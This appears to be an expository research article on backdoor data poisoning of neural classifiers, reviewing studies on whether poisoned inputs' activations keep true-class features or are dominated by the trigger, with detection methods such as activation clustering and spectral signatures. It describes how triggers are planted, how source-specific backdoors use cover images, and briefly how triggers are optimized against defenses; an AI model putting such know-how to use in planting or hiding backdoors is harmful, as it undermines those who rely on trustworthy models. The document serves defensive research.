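# True-class features in the activations of backdoor-poisoned inputs

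## Backdoor poisoning and the activations it leaves behind

A backdoor attack alters a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but makes an error of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker usually does this through data poisoning, which means planting altered examples in the victim's training set. Researchers first demonstrated backdoor attacks on deep neural networks in 2017, and most work since then has studied classifiers.

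A poisoned network often represents the planted examples differently from ordinary examples with the same label. The difference appears in the vector the network computes just before its final decision, and several defenses use this difference to find the poison. Researchers disagree about its cause. The planted examples may keep features of the class they really belong to, or the network may have learned a strong feature for the trigger. Both could be true at once, in which case it matters how much each contributes.

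### The vector before the decision

Most modern classifiers divide into two parts. The larger part, the feature extractor, turns an input $x$ (the pixels of a photograph, say) into a vector, often of several hundred numbers. A single linear layer then turns that vector into one score per class. The vector between them is the penultimate activation, $h(x)$. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, write the network's output in essentially this form:

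$$f(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^\top h(x) + b)$$

Here $W$ holds a weight vector $w_k$ and $b$ holds a constant $b_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The network gives class $t$ a higher score than class $j$ exactly when $(w_t - w_j)^\top h(x) + b_t - b_j$ is positive.

The prediction depends on the penultimate-layer activation $h(x)$ only through a few differences between class scores. The digit-recognition network that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used in *BadNets* has 512 penultimate units and ten classes. The differences between ten scores depend on at most nine directions in the 512-dimensional activation space, so an activation can move along the remaining 503 or more without changing the prediction. Two inputs can therefore get the same label with the same confidence and still have activations that are far apart. The architecture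 doesn't force these activations together, although training may bring them closer.

### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example also comes from *BadNets*. Gu and his co-authors used 8,612 images of US road scenes with three broad classes of sign: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto pictures of stop signs, relabeled those pictures "speed limit", and trained a network on the result. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. With a picture of a bomb or a flower as the sticker, the figures were 94.2% and 93.7%. For the yellow square, average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned network, but accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network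 labeled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence.

In this example, the sticker is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target class, which the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs containing the trigger. "Stop sign" is the source class of the stickered picture, also called its true class. A poisoned input is a training input that the attacker has altered, relabeled, or both. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines attack success rate as the probability that the trained model assigns an input containing the trigger to the target class.

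Authors count poisoning rates in two ways. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes the poisoned share of the whole training set from the poisoned share of one class. If a data set has ten classes of 1,000 images and an attacker adds 100 poisoned images to one of them, the poison makes up about 1% of the data but 9% of the images with the target label. The share within the class is the relevant one for analyzing activations, since the comparison is between inputs with the same label.

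This attack is dirty-label poisoning because the attacker adds the trigger to inputs of other classes and relabels them as the target class. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only inputs that truly belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. In the running example, the attacker would put stickers on genuine speed-limit signs and leave their labels alone. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, tested a similar attack on German traffic signs. They added a faint wave pattern to 20% of the training images of the 50 km/h sign and changed nothing else. When they later added a stronger version of the pattern to other signs, the network misclassified several of them as the 50 km/h sign. The attack generally worked best on other speed-limit signs.

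Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out because correctly labeled images don't force the network to learn the trigger. A stickered stop sign labeled "speed limit" contradicts the clean stop signs in the training set, so the network must either use the sticker or memorize individual pictures. A stickered speed-limit sign with the correct label creates no such contradiction, and as Guo and colleagues point out, the network can classify it from the features it uses for every other speed-limit sign and ignore the sticker.

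The two kinds of poisoning also differ in how the training set relates to what happens later. A poisoned input is something the network trained on. A triggered test input carries the trigger when the finished model is in use, and the network has never seen it before. Under dirty-label poisoning both are typically stop signs with stickers, so it does little harm to speak of them interchangeably. Under clean-label poisoning they have different true classes:

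| Poisoning | Input | True class | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | Poisoned input | Stop sign | Speed limit |
| Dirty-label | Triggered test input | Stop sign | None |
| Clean-label | Poisoned input | Speed limit | Speed limit |
| Clean-label | Triggered test input | Stop sign | None |

If a network trained on clean-label poison separates stickered speed-limit signs from plain ones, leftover stop-sign features cannot be the reason, because those pictures never contained a stop sign. (Some clean-label attacks deliberately blend in features of another class and need separate treatment.) A stickered stop sign shown to the same network at test time might well carry stop-sign features, so a finding about stickered training images need not hold for stickered test images.

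### Which classes the trigger works on

A backdoor is source-agnostic if its trigger works on inputs of any class, and source-specific if it works only on inputs of chosen source classes. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, calls these "class-agnostic" and "class-specific" and notes that most attacks and defenses concern the source-agnostic kind.

A backdoor trained with poisoned images from only one class often works on images from other classes too. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) pasted a box onto 200 German traffic signs from a single source class, 0.5% of the training data, and gave them the target label. The network then assigned 54.6% of triggered images from all classes to the target. With ten source classes and 2,000 poisoned images, it assigned 95.8%. Other researchers call this spillover collateral damage, and Yang,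 Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, stress that the attacker does not intend it.

To make a backdoor properly source-specific, the attacker has to add cover images, which are training images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These train the network to ignore the sticker unless it appears on a stop sign. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, with poison making up 2% of the training data and cover images 0.1%, the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes. A single-source backdoor without cover images, as in the stop-sign example, falls somewhere between the two types.

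### Two groups under one label

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, repeated the stop-sign attack on another set of American traffic signs and looked at the penultimate-layer activations of every training image labeled "speed limit". Projected onto three dimensions, the activations formed two distinct clusters, one of genuine speed limit signs and one of stickered stop signs. The researchers also poisoned a classifier of film reviews by adding a signature to the end of positive reviews and relabeling them as negative. The activations of reviews labeled "negative" formed two clusters, but those of reviews labeled "positive", which contained no poison, did not.

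Separability is how well poisoned inputs can be told apart from clean target-class inputs by their activations. Here it was close to perfect, and the simple clustering algorithm at the core of the activation clustering defense sorted the traffic signs without error. The network produces at least part of this separability. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the same procedure reached nearly 100% accuracy on activations but only 58.6% on raw pixels. With 33% poisoned, accuracy on raw pixels rose to 90.8%, so some of the difference is already present in the images.

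The two groups do not always appear. *FLARE* (2024) plots the activations of 2,000 randomly chosen training samples at various depths of poisoned networks. For one all-to-all attack, in which every class serves as both source and target, the poisoned samples stand apart in shallow and middle layers but less so in deep ones. For another, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a patch, most layers show no evident separation. These plots are two-dimensional and draw samples from the whole training set, so a gap within a single label might not be visible. An all-to-all attack can still leave a gap in the last hidden layer, as it did in Chen and colleagues' digit experiments. The evidence supports saying only that the two groups often appear, and cover images can also make them harder to tell apart.

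Even a clear gap between the activations of poisoned and clean inputs doesn't establish what causes it. Yang and colleagues motivate their detector with a linear classifier in which a poisoned sample is a source-class sample plus a trigger pattern, $b^{(t)} = y^{(s)} + b$. They treat the part of this vector that lies outside the space spanned by the target class's clean samples as a sign of the backdoor. Both the source-class sample and the trigger can contribute to that part, and a detector can work without distinguishing them, so successful detection is weak evidence that either one causes the gap.

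### Three questions about the gap

It helps to write the activation of a poisoned input as a mixture of a source residue, which depends on the input's true class, and a trigger component, which depends on whether the trigger is present. Three questions about this mixture are easy to confuse.

The activations of a poisoned input may still encode its true class. Suppose an attacker has put stickers on both stop signs and yield signs and labeled them all as speed limits. The true class is still encoded, even if only faintly, if one can tell from the activations alone which of the poisoned pictures show stop signs. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, at least somewhere in the network. It reports that subtracting an estimated trigger direction from a hidden representation lets the later layers recover the true label, which would be hard if the information were gone. However,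 the layer where this works varies with the attack and need not be the penultimate one.

That encoding might not help separate poisoned inputs from clean ones. The features that distinguish stop signs from yield signs could vary just as widely among genuine speed-limit signs, which would make them useless for finding the poison. The source residue helps only if it gives poisoned inputs activations that are rare among clean members of the target class.

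The residue could help and still be small compared with the trigger's contribution. Measuring the trigger's contribution requires the activations for the same picture with and without the sticker. Iwahana and colleagues call the difference between the two the trigger-activated change, $h(x+\delta) - h(x)$, where $\delta$ is the trigger. If this change were the same for every picture, the activation of a stickered stop sign would equal that of the plain stop sign plus a fixed vector, and its stop-sign features would survive intact. If the sticker instead suppresses those features, the change depends on the picture and the residue shrinks. Expressing either case in percentages requires a formula for splitting the gap.

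A network can encode the true class of poisoned inputs, and that class can help detect them, even when the trigger has by far the largest effect on the activations. In an invented example, clean speed-limit signs scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The sticker shifts all poisoned signs by 8 along one direction. Stop signs and yield signs both sit at 3 along a second direction, which separates them from speed-limit signs. Along a third direction, stop signs lie at +0.5 and yield signs at −0.5, each with a scatter of only 0.1. The third direction distinguishes stop from yield almost perfectly but is nearly useless for finding poison, because both values fall well inside the range of clean signs. The second direction would expose most of the poison even to someone who ignored the sticker's shift.

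The literature offers two main views on how much a poisoned input's activations reflect its true class. Chen and colleagues argue that the network recognizes features of the source class along with the trigger, so poisoned activations stay close to their source class and away from the target class. Tang and colleagues argue that in ordinary, source-agnostic backdoors, the trigger mostly determines the activation, whatever else the image shows.

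*BadNets* reports that three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of its stop-sign network became active if and only if the sticker was present. On average, the sticker did not affect the other neurons in that layer. This is consistent with the layer containing both a strong trigger feature and intact stop-sign features. But two more layers lie between those neurons and the final scores, and they may strengthen one signal or discard the other before the penultimate activation.

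## The view that poisoned inputs stay close to their true class

Chen and colleagues argue that the poisoned network has different reasons for labeling a genuine speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit". It relies on speed-limit features for the genuine sign, and on stop-sign features combined with the trigger (the sticker) for the stop sign. They expect the network's activations to reflect this difference.

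Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, start from the same premise. They treat the neurons of a hidden layer as high-level features of the input. A clean input has the features of its own class, while a triggered one has the features of both its true class and the trigger, so they expect the two representations to differ considerably. The trigger's features alone could produce such a difference. Chen and colleagues go further and predict that poisoned activations lie near those of clean inputs from the source class.

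The argument for this view has two premises. The first is that a poisoned input largely resembles its source class. A stop sign with a Post-it note on it is still mostly a stop sign. The second is that a network with a successful backdoor can still distinguish clean stop signs from clean speed-limit signs, so the activations of those two classes must differ. The activations of the stop sign with the note should therefore be close to those of other stop signs. Variation within a class should affect the activations less, because the network never had to learn it.

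This view is plausible. The network needs stop-sign features to classify clean stop signs, and a small trigger sticker leaves most of the sign visible, so many of those features should still activate. If the trigger can outweigh them in the final scores, there is no obvious reason for training to suppress them.

But the second premise supports less than it seems to. Let $m$ be the network's score for the source class minus its score for the target class, which depends on the activation along a single direction. For the network to distinguish the two classes, $m$ must be positive for clean stop signs and negative for clean speed-limit signs. For the backdoor to work, $m$ must also be negative for stickered stop signs. If $m$ is +6 for clean stop signs and −6 for clean speed-limit signs, any stickered stop sign that the network classifies as a speed limit has an $m$ closer to −6. So the argument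 guarantees a difference between the classes only along a direction in which the poisoned input must be on the target's side.

A source residue can still exist in other directions, or the poisoned inputs may cross the boundary without going as far as clean speed-limit signs do. But the network's ability to distinguish clean signs doesn't establish either possibility. The argument has to rest on the first premise, specifically the assumption that inputs with similar pixels have similar activations. This assumption needs evidence because, in a backdoor, a few pixels have a large effect on the output.

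### How activation clustering works

Chen and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from their defense, activation clustering. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training input through it, and records the activations of the last hidden layer. On handwritten digits, using this layer alone detected poisoned inputs better than using several layers together. The defender then groups the activations by class and analyzes each class separately.

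Chen and colleagues next reduce each activation to ten numbers, because distances become less informative in spaces with very many dimensions. They use independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary as independently as possible. Six or fourteen components worked about as well as ten. They then divide the points into two clusters with an algorithm called 2-means, which places two centers, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

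Since 2-means also divides a clean class in two, the defender has to decide whether either cluster is poison. One clue is the relative size of the clusters. Clean classes often split fairly evenly, with 70/30 the most uneven case, while a digit class with 15% poison split 85/15. Another clue is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison, even though clustering perfectly separated the poisoned inputs from the clean ones. Clustering can therefore detect poison accurately even when the gap between clusters is small compared with the scatter of the points.

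The clusters also do not preserve the size of the gap in the original activations. Most implementations of independent component analysis rescale every component to the same variance, so a direction with a small difference can count as much as one with a large difference. This does not harm detection, but it makes the clusters a poor guide to the relative sizes of the source residue and the trigger component.

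### What the detection results establish

For the main digit experiment, Chen and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They inverted a few pixels in the bottom-right corner of some images and labeled each one as the next digit, so a 5 with the trigger was labeled "6". With 10% poison, 2-means was 99.97% accurate on activations. It was only 58.6% accurate on raw pixels, whereas calling every image clean would have scored about 90%. On raw pixels, it was evidently dividing most digits by something other than poison, presumably ordinary differences in handwriting.

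The perfect score on traffic signs held with either 15% or 33% poison, and the film reviews, with 10% poison, also gave 100%.

These results fit the view, but the trigger could explain them equally well. Every poisoned input in these experiments had both a trigger and a true class that differed from its label, while clean inputs with the same label had neither. Separating the two causes would require testing stop signs labeled "speed limit" without a sticker, or correctly labeled speed-limit signs with one, and Chen and colleagues did not test either. The comparison with raw pixels doesn't separate the causes either, because training can lead the network to amplify both the difference between a 5 and a 6 and the pattern in the corner.

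The clustering procedure also does not use the claim about source-class features, and other authors have described it with and without that claim. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), several of whom also worked on the original, repeat its explanation almost word for word in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), which presents an attack on malware classifiers, also mentions both the source class and the trigger. By contrast, Guo and colleagues write that the network relies on the trigger for poisoned inputs and on genuine class features for clean ones. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), which applies the method to network traffic, attributes the two clusters to distinct neurons that respond to the trigger. Repetition of the source-class explanation in later papers therefore adds little support for it.

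Guo and colleagues report work by Xiang and others in which 2-means often failed to separate the poison when the trigger was subtle, such as a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Changing one pixel leaves nearly all of the true-class content in place, so if that content alone produced the gap, a fainter trigger shouldn't have made clustering harder. But the gap had not vanished. When Xiang and others replaced 2-means with a more flexible clustering method, their defense caught between 96.2% and 98.9% of the poison. These results suggest that the trigger affects the size or shape of the gap, but they don't rule out a contribution from the true class.

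Evidence from *Jigsaw Puzzle* favors the source-class view. The attack's poisoned samples contain a trigger, but their true class matches their label, "benign", and activation clustering found too little separation to detect them. However, the attack is meant to protect only chosen malware, and its trigger may leave a weaker mark on the activations than a sticker that works on any input. The low separation could be due to either the matching labels or a weaker trigger.

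### Poison from several classes

Chen and colleagues also tried to make their method fail. A varied class might split into its natural subgroups, and poisoned inputs from several classes might split by source class. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class, "7+", and used it as both a source and a target. They also added poisoned images from two other classes to the warning signs, a varied class that includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights.

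| True class of the poison | Target class | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7+ | 99.93% |
| 7+ | 0 | 99.98% |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 0 | 99.97% |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 7+ | 99.90% |
| Stop and speed-limit signs | Warning signs | 100% |

These tests show that the defense is robust, but they are slightly awkward for the explanation behind it. The network has to distinguish clean 4s, 5s and 6s. If each poisoned digit stayed close to its own class, the poison should form three groups, yet 2-means put nearly all of it in one cluster. That could happen if the three groups lay much closer to one another than to the 7+ class. A shared trigger would also draw them together, and it requires no assumption about how the digits happen to be arranged. (Tang and colleagues vary the number of source classes deliberately, which is a more direct test.)

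The most direct evidence for the view is a plot from the experiment with poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s, which shows the activations of everything labeled 7+ alongside those of clean 4s, 5s and 6s. Chen and colleagues observe that the poisoned activations cluster together, close to the clean activations from their source classes. They also note that the clean 7s, 8s and 9s are much less separated from one another, and suspect that this is because the network never had to distinguish digits that shared a label.

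The plot uses one color for all the correctly detected poison and another for all the clean 4s, 5s and 6s, so it can't show whether a poisoned 4 lies near the clean 4s in particular. At most, it shows that the poison as a whole lies near the three source classes as a whole, a much weaker trace of the true class.

It also shows only the first three principal components, the three perpendicular directions along which the plotted activations vary most. Projecting points onto such directions can shrink the distance between them but never increase it. If $P$ is the projection, then

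$$\lVert P h_1 - P h_2 \rVert \le \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert$$

for any two activations $h_1$ and $h_2$. Points that are far apart in the plot really are far apart, while points that are close together in the plot may be far apart in the full space. So the plot is good evidence that the poison lies away from clean 7+ digits, and poor evidence that it lies near clean 4s, 5s and 6s. Some distance from the source classes must exist, because the network gives the poisoned and clean versions different labels. The poison was also only 15% of one class. A trigger component found in so few of the points might contribute too little to the overall variation to appear among the first three directions.

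The plot is evidence against the extreme possibility that the trigger moves a poisoned digit all the way into the target class's cluster and leaves no visible difference. But it can't distinguish a digit that has barely moved from one that the trigger has pushed far along a fourth direction.

### Reclassifying the removed poison

Chen and colleagues prefer to decide whether a cluster is poison by exclusionary reclassification, which might look like a direct measurement of true-class features. The defender removes the suspect cluster from the training data, trains a new network on the rest, and has it classify the removed inputs. Let $l$ be the number of removed inputs that the new network assigns their training label, and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other class. With the default threshold, the defender treats the cluster as poison if $l/p$ is below 1.

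The test worked in all ten reported classes. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. In nine of the ten classes, the new network assigned between 90% and 99% of the removed cluster to its source class.

However, these percentages describe a different network. Angel, Chen and Ludwig (2021), in their patent application *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Using Exclusionary Reclassification*, state that a second model, trained on the remaining data, classifies the inputs. If the defender has removed all the poison, this model has never learned the backdoor, and the sticker is just an unfamiliar mark. Its answers show that a network without the backdoor can still recognize a stickered stop sign, but not what the poisoned network's activations contain. The second network would give the same answers even if the poisoned network discarded every trace of the true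 class.

The same limit applies to the cluster summaries that Chen and colleagues suggest for human reviewers. The characteristic words of the poisoned cluster of film reviews included "good" and "fun", although every review in it was labeled "negative". Those words come from the text of the reviews, so they show the true class of the inputs but not how the network represents it.

Speed-limit signs were the exception among the ten classes. The new network assigned only 45% of the removed cluster to its source class, stop signs, and 0% to speed limits, so more than half must have gone to the three remaining classes, restriction, warning and yield signs. Chen and colleagues don't explain this. Mixed sources of poison can't be the reason, because all the poison in this class came from stop signs, and the warning-sign class, which had poison from two sources, scored 99%. The sticker may have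 hidden enough of these 32-by-32-pixel images to confuse a network that hadn't been trained on it. A reporting error is also possible, because the printed ratio of 0.13 doesn't follow from 0% and 45%, even allowing for rounding. If the 45% figure is right, the poisoned network separated these signs perfectly even though the new network recognized the true class of fewer than half. That would be a reason not to treat the reclassification rate as a measure of what causes the gap.

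One experiment does start from the poisoned network. After training a digit classifier on 33% poison, Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned images their correct labels and continued training. Test error for each digit, on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%. This took 14 passes through the corrected images, whereas training a new network from scratch took 80 passes through the full data set. The quick recovery suggests that the poisoned network still had useful features for the true classes. But classifying clean digits requires those features anyway, and the extra training changed the network's weights, perhaps mainly by reducing the effect of the corner pattern. The network could therefore have had these features even if they were weak or absent in its original activations for triggered images.

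## The view that the trigger dominates the activation

Stop-sign features are poor evidence for the label "speed limit", because every clean stop sign in the training set has them and has a different label. The sticker appears only on pictures labeled "speed limit", so the sticker alone predicts that label perfectly. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that training will therefore amplify the trigger's signal, making poisoned inputs easier to tell from clean ones.

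The gradient of the training loss suggests how this could work. Classifiers usually train by reducing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the training label. For an input with label $t$, the change in the activation that reduces this loss fastest is in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = w_t - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network currently gives to class $k$. If the network is nearly certain that a stickered stop sign is a stop sign, this direction is roughly $w_t - w_s$, where $s$ is the source class. Changing the response to stop-sign features can't move the activation that way without spoiling the predictions for clean stop signs, but a stronger response to the sticker can. The push fades as $p_t$ approaches 1, so the argument predicts a trigger signal strong enough to settle the label, and doesn't say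 how much stronger it will get.

This explanation is incomplete, because the gradient pushes the stickered stop sign toward the side of the decision where genuine speed-limit signs already are, which by itself would bring the two groups together. They stay apart if the sticker raises the speed-limit score through different neurons. Suppose two neurons raise the score equally, one responding to the digits on a speed-limit sign and the other to the sticker. A genuine sign might have activations (6, 0) and a stickered stop sign (0, 6). The neurons add the same amount to both signs' scores, but the activations are about 8.5 apart. If training had made the digit neuron respond to the sticker instead, the two signs would have had the same activations. *BadNets* reported neurons that became active only when the sticker was present, which suggests that networks sometimes learn a separate detector.

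### The spectral signature

Tran and colleagues tested their argument on CIFAR-10. In one attack they changed a single pixel in pictures of planes and labeled them "bird", and in another they did the same to pictures of cars and labeled them "cat". As few as 250 poisoned images, alongside 5,000 clean ones with the same label, made the network misclassify about 90% of triggered test images.

Their defense looks at all the training images with one label. It subtracts the average activation $\bar h$ from each activation and finds the direction $v$ along which the results vary most. Each image then gets an outlier score:

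$$\tau_i = \big((h(x_i) - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. They remove 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images they expect.

This works because two groups with different averages add variance along the line between them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the images with this label, $\Delta$ the difference between the two group averages, and $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ the covariances of the clean and poisoned groups. The covariance of the mixture is

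$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term produces the spectral signature. If $\Delta$ is long enough, this term pulls $v$ toward the line between the groups, and the poisoned images get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ is sufficient when neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. To meet this condition with 5% poison, the averages would have to be about 11 standard deviations apart.

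In practice, the defense often removed every poisoned image even though the gap was smaller than the proof requires. Adding the poisoned planes moved the average activation of the "bird" images by 6.2, and adding the poisoned cars moved the "cat" average by 7.3. The average moves by $\varepsilon\lVert\Delta\rVert$, so if these experiments used 500 poisoned images, as the paper's plots do, the poisoned groups lay about 68 and 81 from the clean ones. The clean averages had lengths of 79 and 89. The largest singular value, which measures the total variation along $v$, rose from 1,194 to 1,613 for birds and from 1,017 to 1,884 for cats. By the same arithmetic, the gaps were roughly four and six standard deviations along the direction in which the clean images vary most, fewer than the eight the proof requires at this poisoning rate.

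On raw pixels the method failed, even when Tran and colleagues turned off the random flips and shifts that would have moved the trigger around. Something in training must therefore enlarge the difference between the groups. (They took their measurements slightly before the penultimate activation, but the defense also worked on many of the network's other late layers.)

However, all the poisoned images labeled as birds were images of planes. The vector $\Delta$ from clean birds to poisoned planes contains whatever the network computes from the altered pixel and whatever it still computes from the plane, and the spectral signature depends only on their sum. The reported statistics don't include the distance between clean planes and clean birds. If that distance were also about 68, plane features alone could account for the size of the gap. The case for the trigger here rests on the argument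 about training, because the measurements show only that training amplifies something.

### A model of the amplification

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, put the argument about training on firmer ground by solving a very small case exactly. Their data come from two classes with averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of the first class, adds a trigger $\alpha v$ of strength $\alpha$, and gives these points the label of the second. The classifier is a single neuron,

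$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

with a linear part and one quadratic feature that looks along the direction $u$. If $u$ is at right angles to the trigger, training leaves the quadratic feature switched off. If $u$ overlaps with the trigger, poisoning switches it on and it becomes a trigger detector.

An attacker who uses a hundredth as much poison needs a trigger ten times as strong without the detector, but only about three times as strong with it. Seddik and Seddik also found that neural networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate when they could learn new features than when their features were frozen. Their proof assumes that $u$ matches the trigger as closely as possible, but when they also trained $u$ by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger was still 60% to 95% of the maximum.

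This supports the claim that training builds a strong trigger feature, but not the further claim that the true class disappears. A poisoned point in the model has average $\mu + \alpha v$, so it contains the full signal of its source class, and the linear part of the neuron must keep responding to that signal to classify clean points. The detector determines the output by outweighing that signal. Unlike a single neuron, a network with many layers could discard the signal before the output.

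### Outweighing the true class or bypassing it

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) give two explanations of why poisoned and clean inputs separate in the network's activations in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The first is that the network has to push a poisoned input out of its true class and into the target class, so it learns an excessively strong signal for the trigger that overwhelms all other features. The second is that the network fits the poisoned inputs with a shortcut, a rule based solely on the trigger. It would then be learning two nearly unrelated tasks, and training would do little to make it represent their inputs alike. Qi and colleagues describe these explanations as heuristic and complementary.

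Both give the trigger the main role, but they have different consequences for the source residue. If the trigger has to overwhelm stop-sign features, those features must still be present when it does. Suppose they contribute −6 to the speed-limit score relative to the stop score. The sticker must then contribute +12 to leave a comfortable margin of +6, and the activation contains both contributions. The larger the stop-sign contribution, the larger the trigger's must be. Consistent with this, *Kill it with FIRE* finds that later layers recover the true label once the estimated trigger direction is removed.

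With a shortcut, the model fits the poisoned images without using the stop-sign features, but those features may or may not survive in the activations. So the second explanation, although it seems to conflict more with the source-class view, makes no firm prediction about the residue.

There is some evidence that networks learn the trigger as a shortcut. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defense that adds a shortcut branch to the network, on the assumption that this branch will learn the poisoned samples early in training. An attacker who knows about the branch can optimize a trigger against it. In a test of this attack, the success rate was 55.6% in the shortcut branch and 99.8% in the original branch. But when the defender then trained a network on the poisoned data, the shortcut branch still learned the poisoned samples first. This suggests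 that the trigger rule is easy to learn, but it doesn't show what else a network computes from the same image.

A trigger could also suppress features of the true class. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) reports signs of this in language models. The study breaks a model's activations into separate features and compares them in clean and poisoned models, with and without the trigger. Some features respond strongly only when a poisoned model processes a triggered input. A second group is active in every other condition but collapses in this one, apparently because the backdoor suppresses processing of the source class. A third group is active on clean inputs and becomes stronger with the trigger. The study selected the features that contributed most to the change in the model's output, so it can't show what share of all source-class features collapses. In an image classifier,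 a similar mixture would mean that the activation of a stickered stop sign is neither the plain sign's activation plus a fixed vector nor a pure trigger signal.

### Varying the number of source classes

Tran's attacks each used a single source class, so they couldn't separate the trigger from the true class. Tang and colleagues varied the number of source classes on GTSRB, the German traffic-sign data set, while keeping the trigger and target fixed. They used one to ten of its 43 classes as sources and took 200 images from each. As a control, they also trained networks on larger numbers of poisoned images from one class. The table gives the share of triggered images from all classes that the network assigned to the target, averaged over five runs.

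| Poisoned images | All from one source class | 200 from each of several source classes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.6% | |
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (2 classes) |
| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (3 classes) |
| 800 | | 78.2% (4 classes) |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (5 classes) |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (10 classes) |

Using 2,000 images from one class instead of 200 raised the rate by 12.5 points, and spreading the 2,000 over ten classes raised it by another 28.7, to 95.8%. Variety among the source classes therefore matters more than the number of images. The trigger must also have worked on most of the 33 classes that contributed no poison, since the ten source classes alone couldn't have brought the rate that high.

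A plausible reason is that poison from one class fits two rules equally well. The network could learn that a sticker means "speed limit", or that a sticker on a stop sign does. Adding more stickered stop signs doesn't favor either rule, because both predict the poisoned label for all of them. Each new source class makes the second rule more complicated but doesn't change the first.

Tang and colleagues conclude from the 54.6% that the trigger mostly determines the activation of a poisoned image. They reason that if 200 pictures of one kind of sign can make a trigger work on more than half of all signs, the network has probably learned to recognize the trigger separately from the object.

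The same number is also evidence against complete dominance. The trigger worked on 99.6% of images from the source class and on 54.6% of images overall, so in nearly half of all cases the rest of the image was enough to keep it out of the target class. The prediction depends only on the penultimate activation, so triggered images with different predictions must have different activations, and something other than the trigger must account for the difference.

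Neither reading shows what proportion of the activation comes from the trigger, because a success rate only counts the images that cross a threshold. If the class features are worth −10, a trigger that adds 9 to the target's relative score fails and one that adds 11 succeeds, though the trigger is a large part of the activation in both cases. A modestly stronger trigger component could therefore raise the success rate from 54.6% to 95.8%, so the rise doesn't mean that the class features nearly vanished from the activations. Most of these test images also came from classes that contributed no poison. They show that the features of a yield sign can overcome the trigger, which is only indirect evidence about stop signs that the network has learned to classify as speed limits.

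### The trigger without an object

Tang and colleagues also put the trigger on random images from outside the network's classes. The network assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class, even when all the poisoned training images came from one source class. For most of the other poisoning set-ups, the figure was 100%.

This is the best evidence for a separate trigger feature. If the network had learned only the rule about stickers on stop signs, these images should not have activated the backdoor, since they contain no stop sign. The trigger evidently works without source-class features. The published results don't include a rate for the same images without the trigger, which matters a little because a network can tend to put unfamiliar images into one class. But that class is unlikely to be the target every time by chance.

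The trigger did better on images of nothing in particular (98.7%) than on traffic signs in general (54.6%). Class features seem to act mainly by opposing the trigger, and where there are none, even a moderate trigger signal can decide the label. The two results are therefore consistent, since the trigger is sufficient on its own but often not when class features compete with it. An experiment without competing features can't measure how much of a stickered stop sign's activation comes from the stop sign.

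More direct evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who plotted the activations of poisoned images from two source classes in a clean network and in a poisoned one. The clean network separated the two classes easily. In the poisoned network they could not be completely separated, but they were still apart from the clean images of the target class. Poisoned training seems to have brought the two source classes closer together, as we would expect if the trigger dominated the activation and the source-class features did not stay intact.

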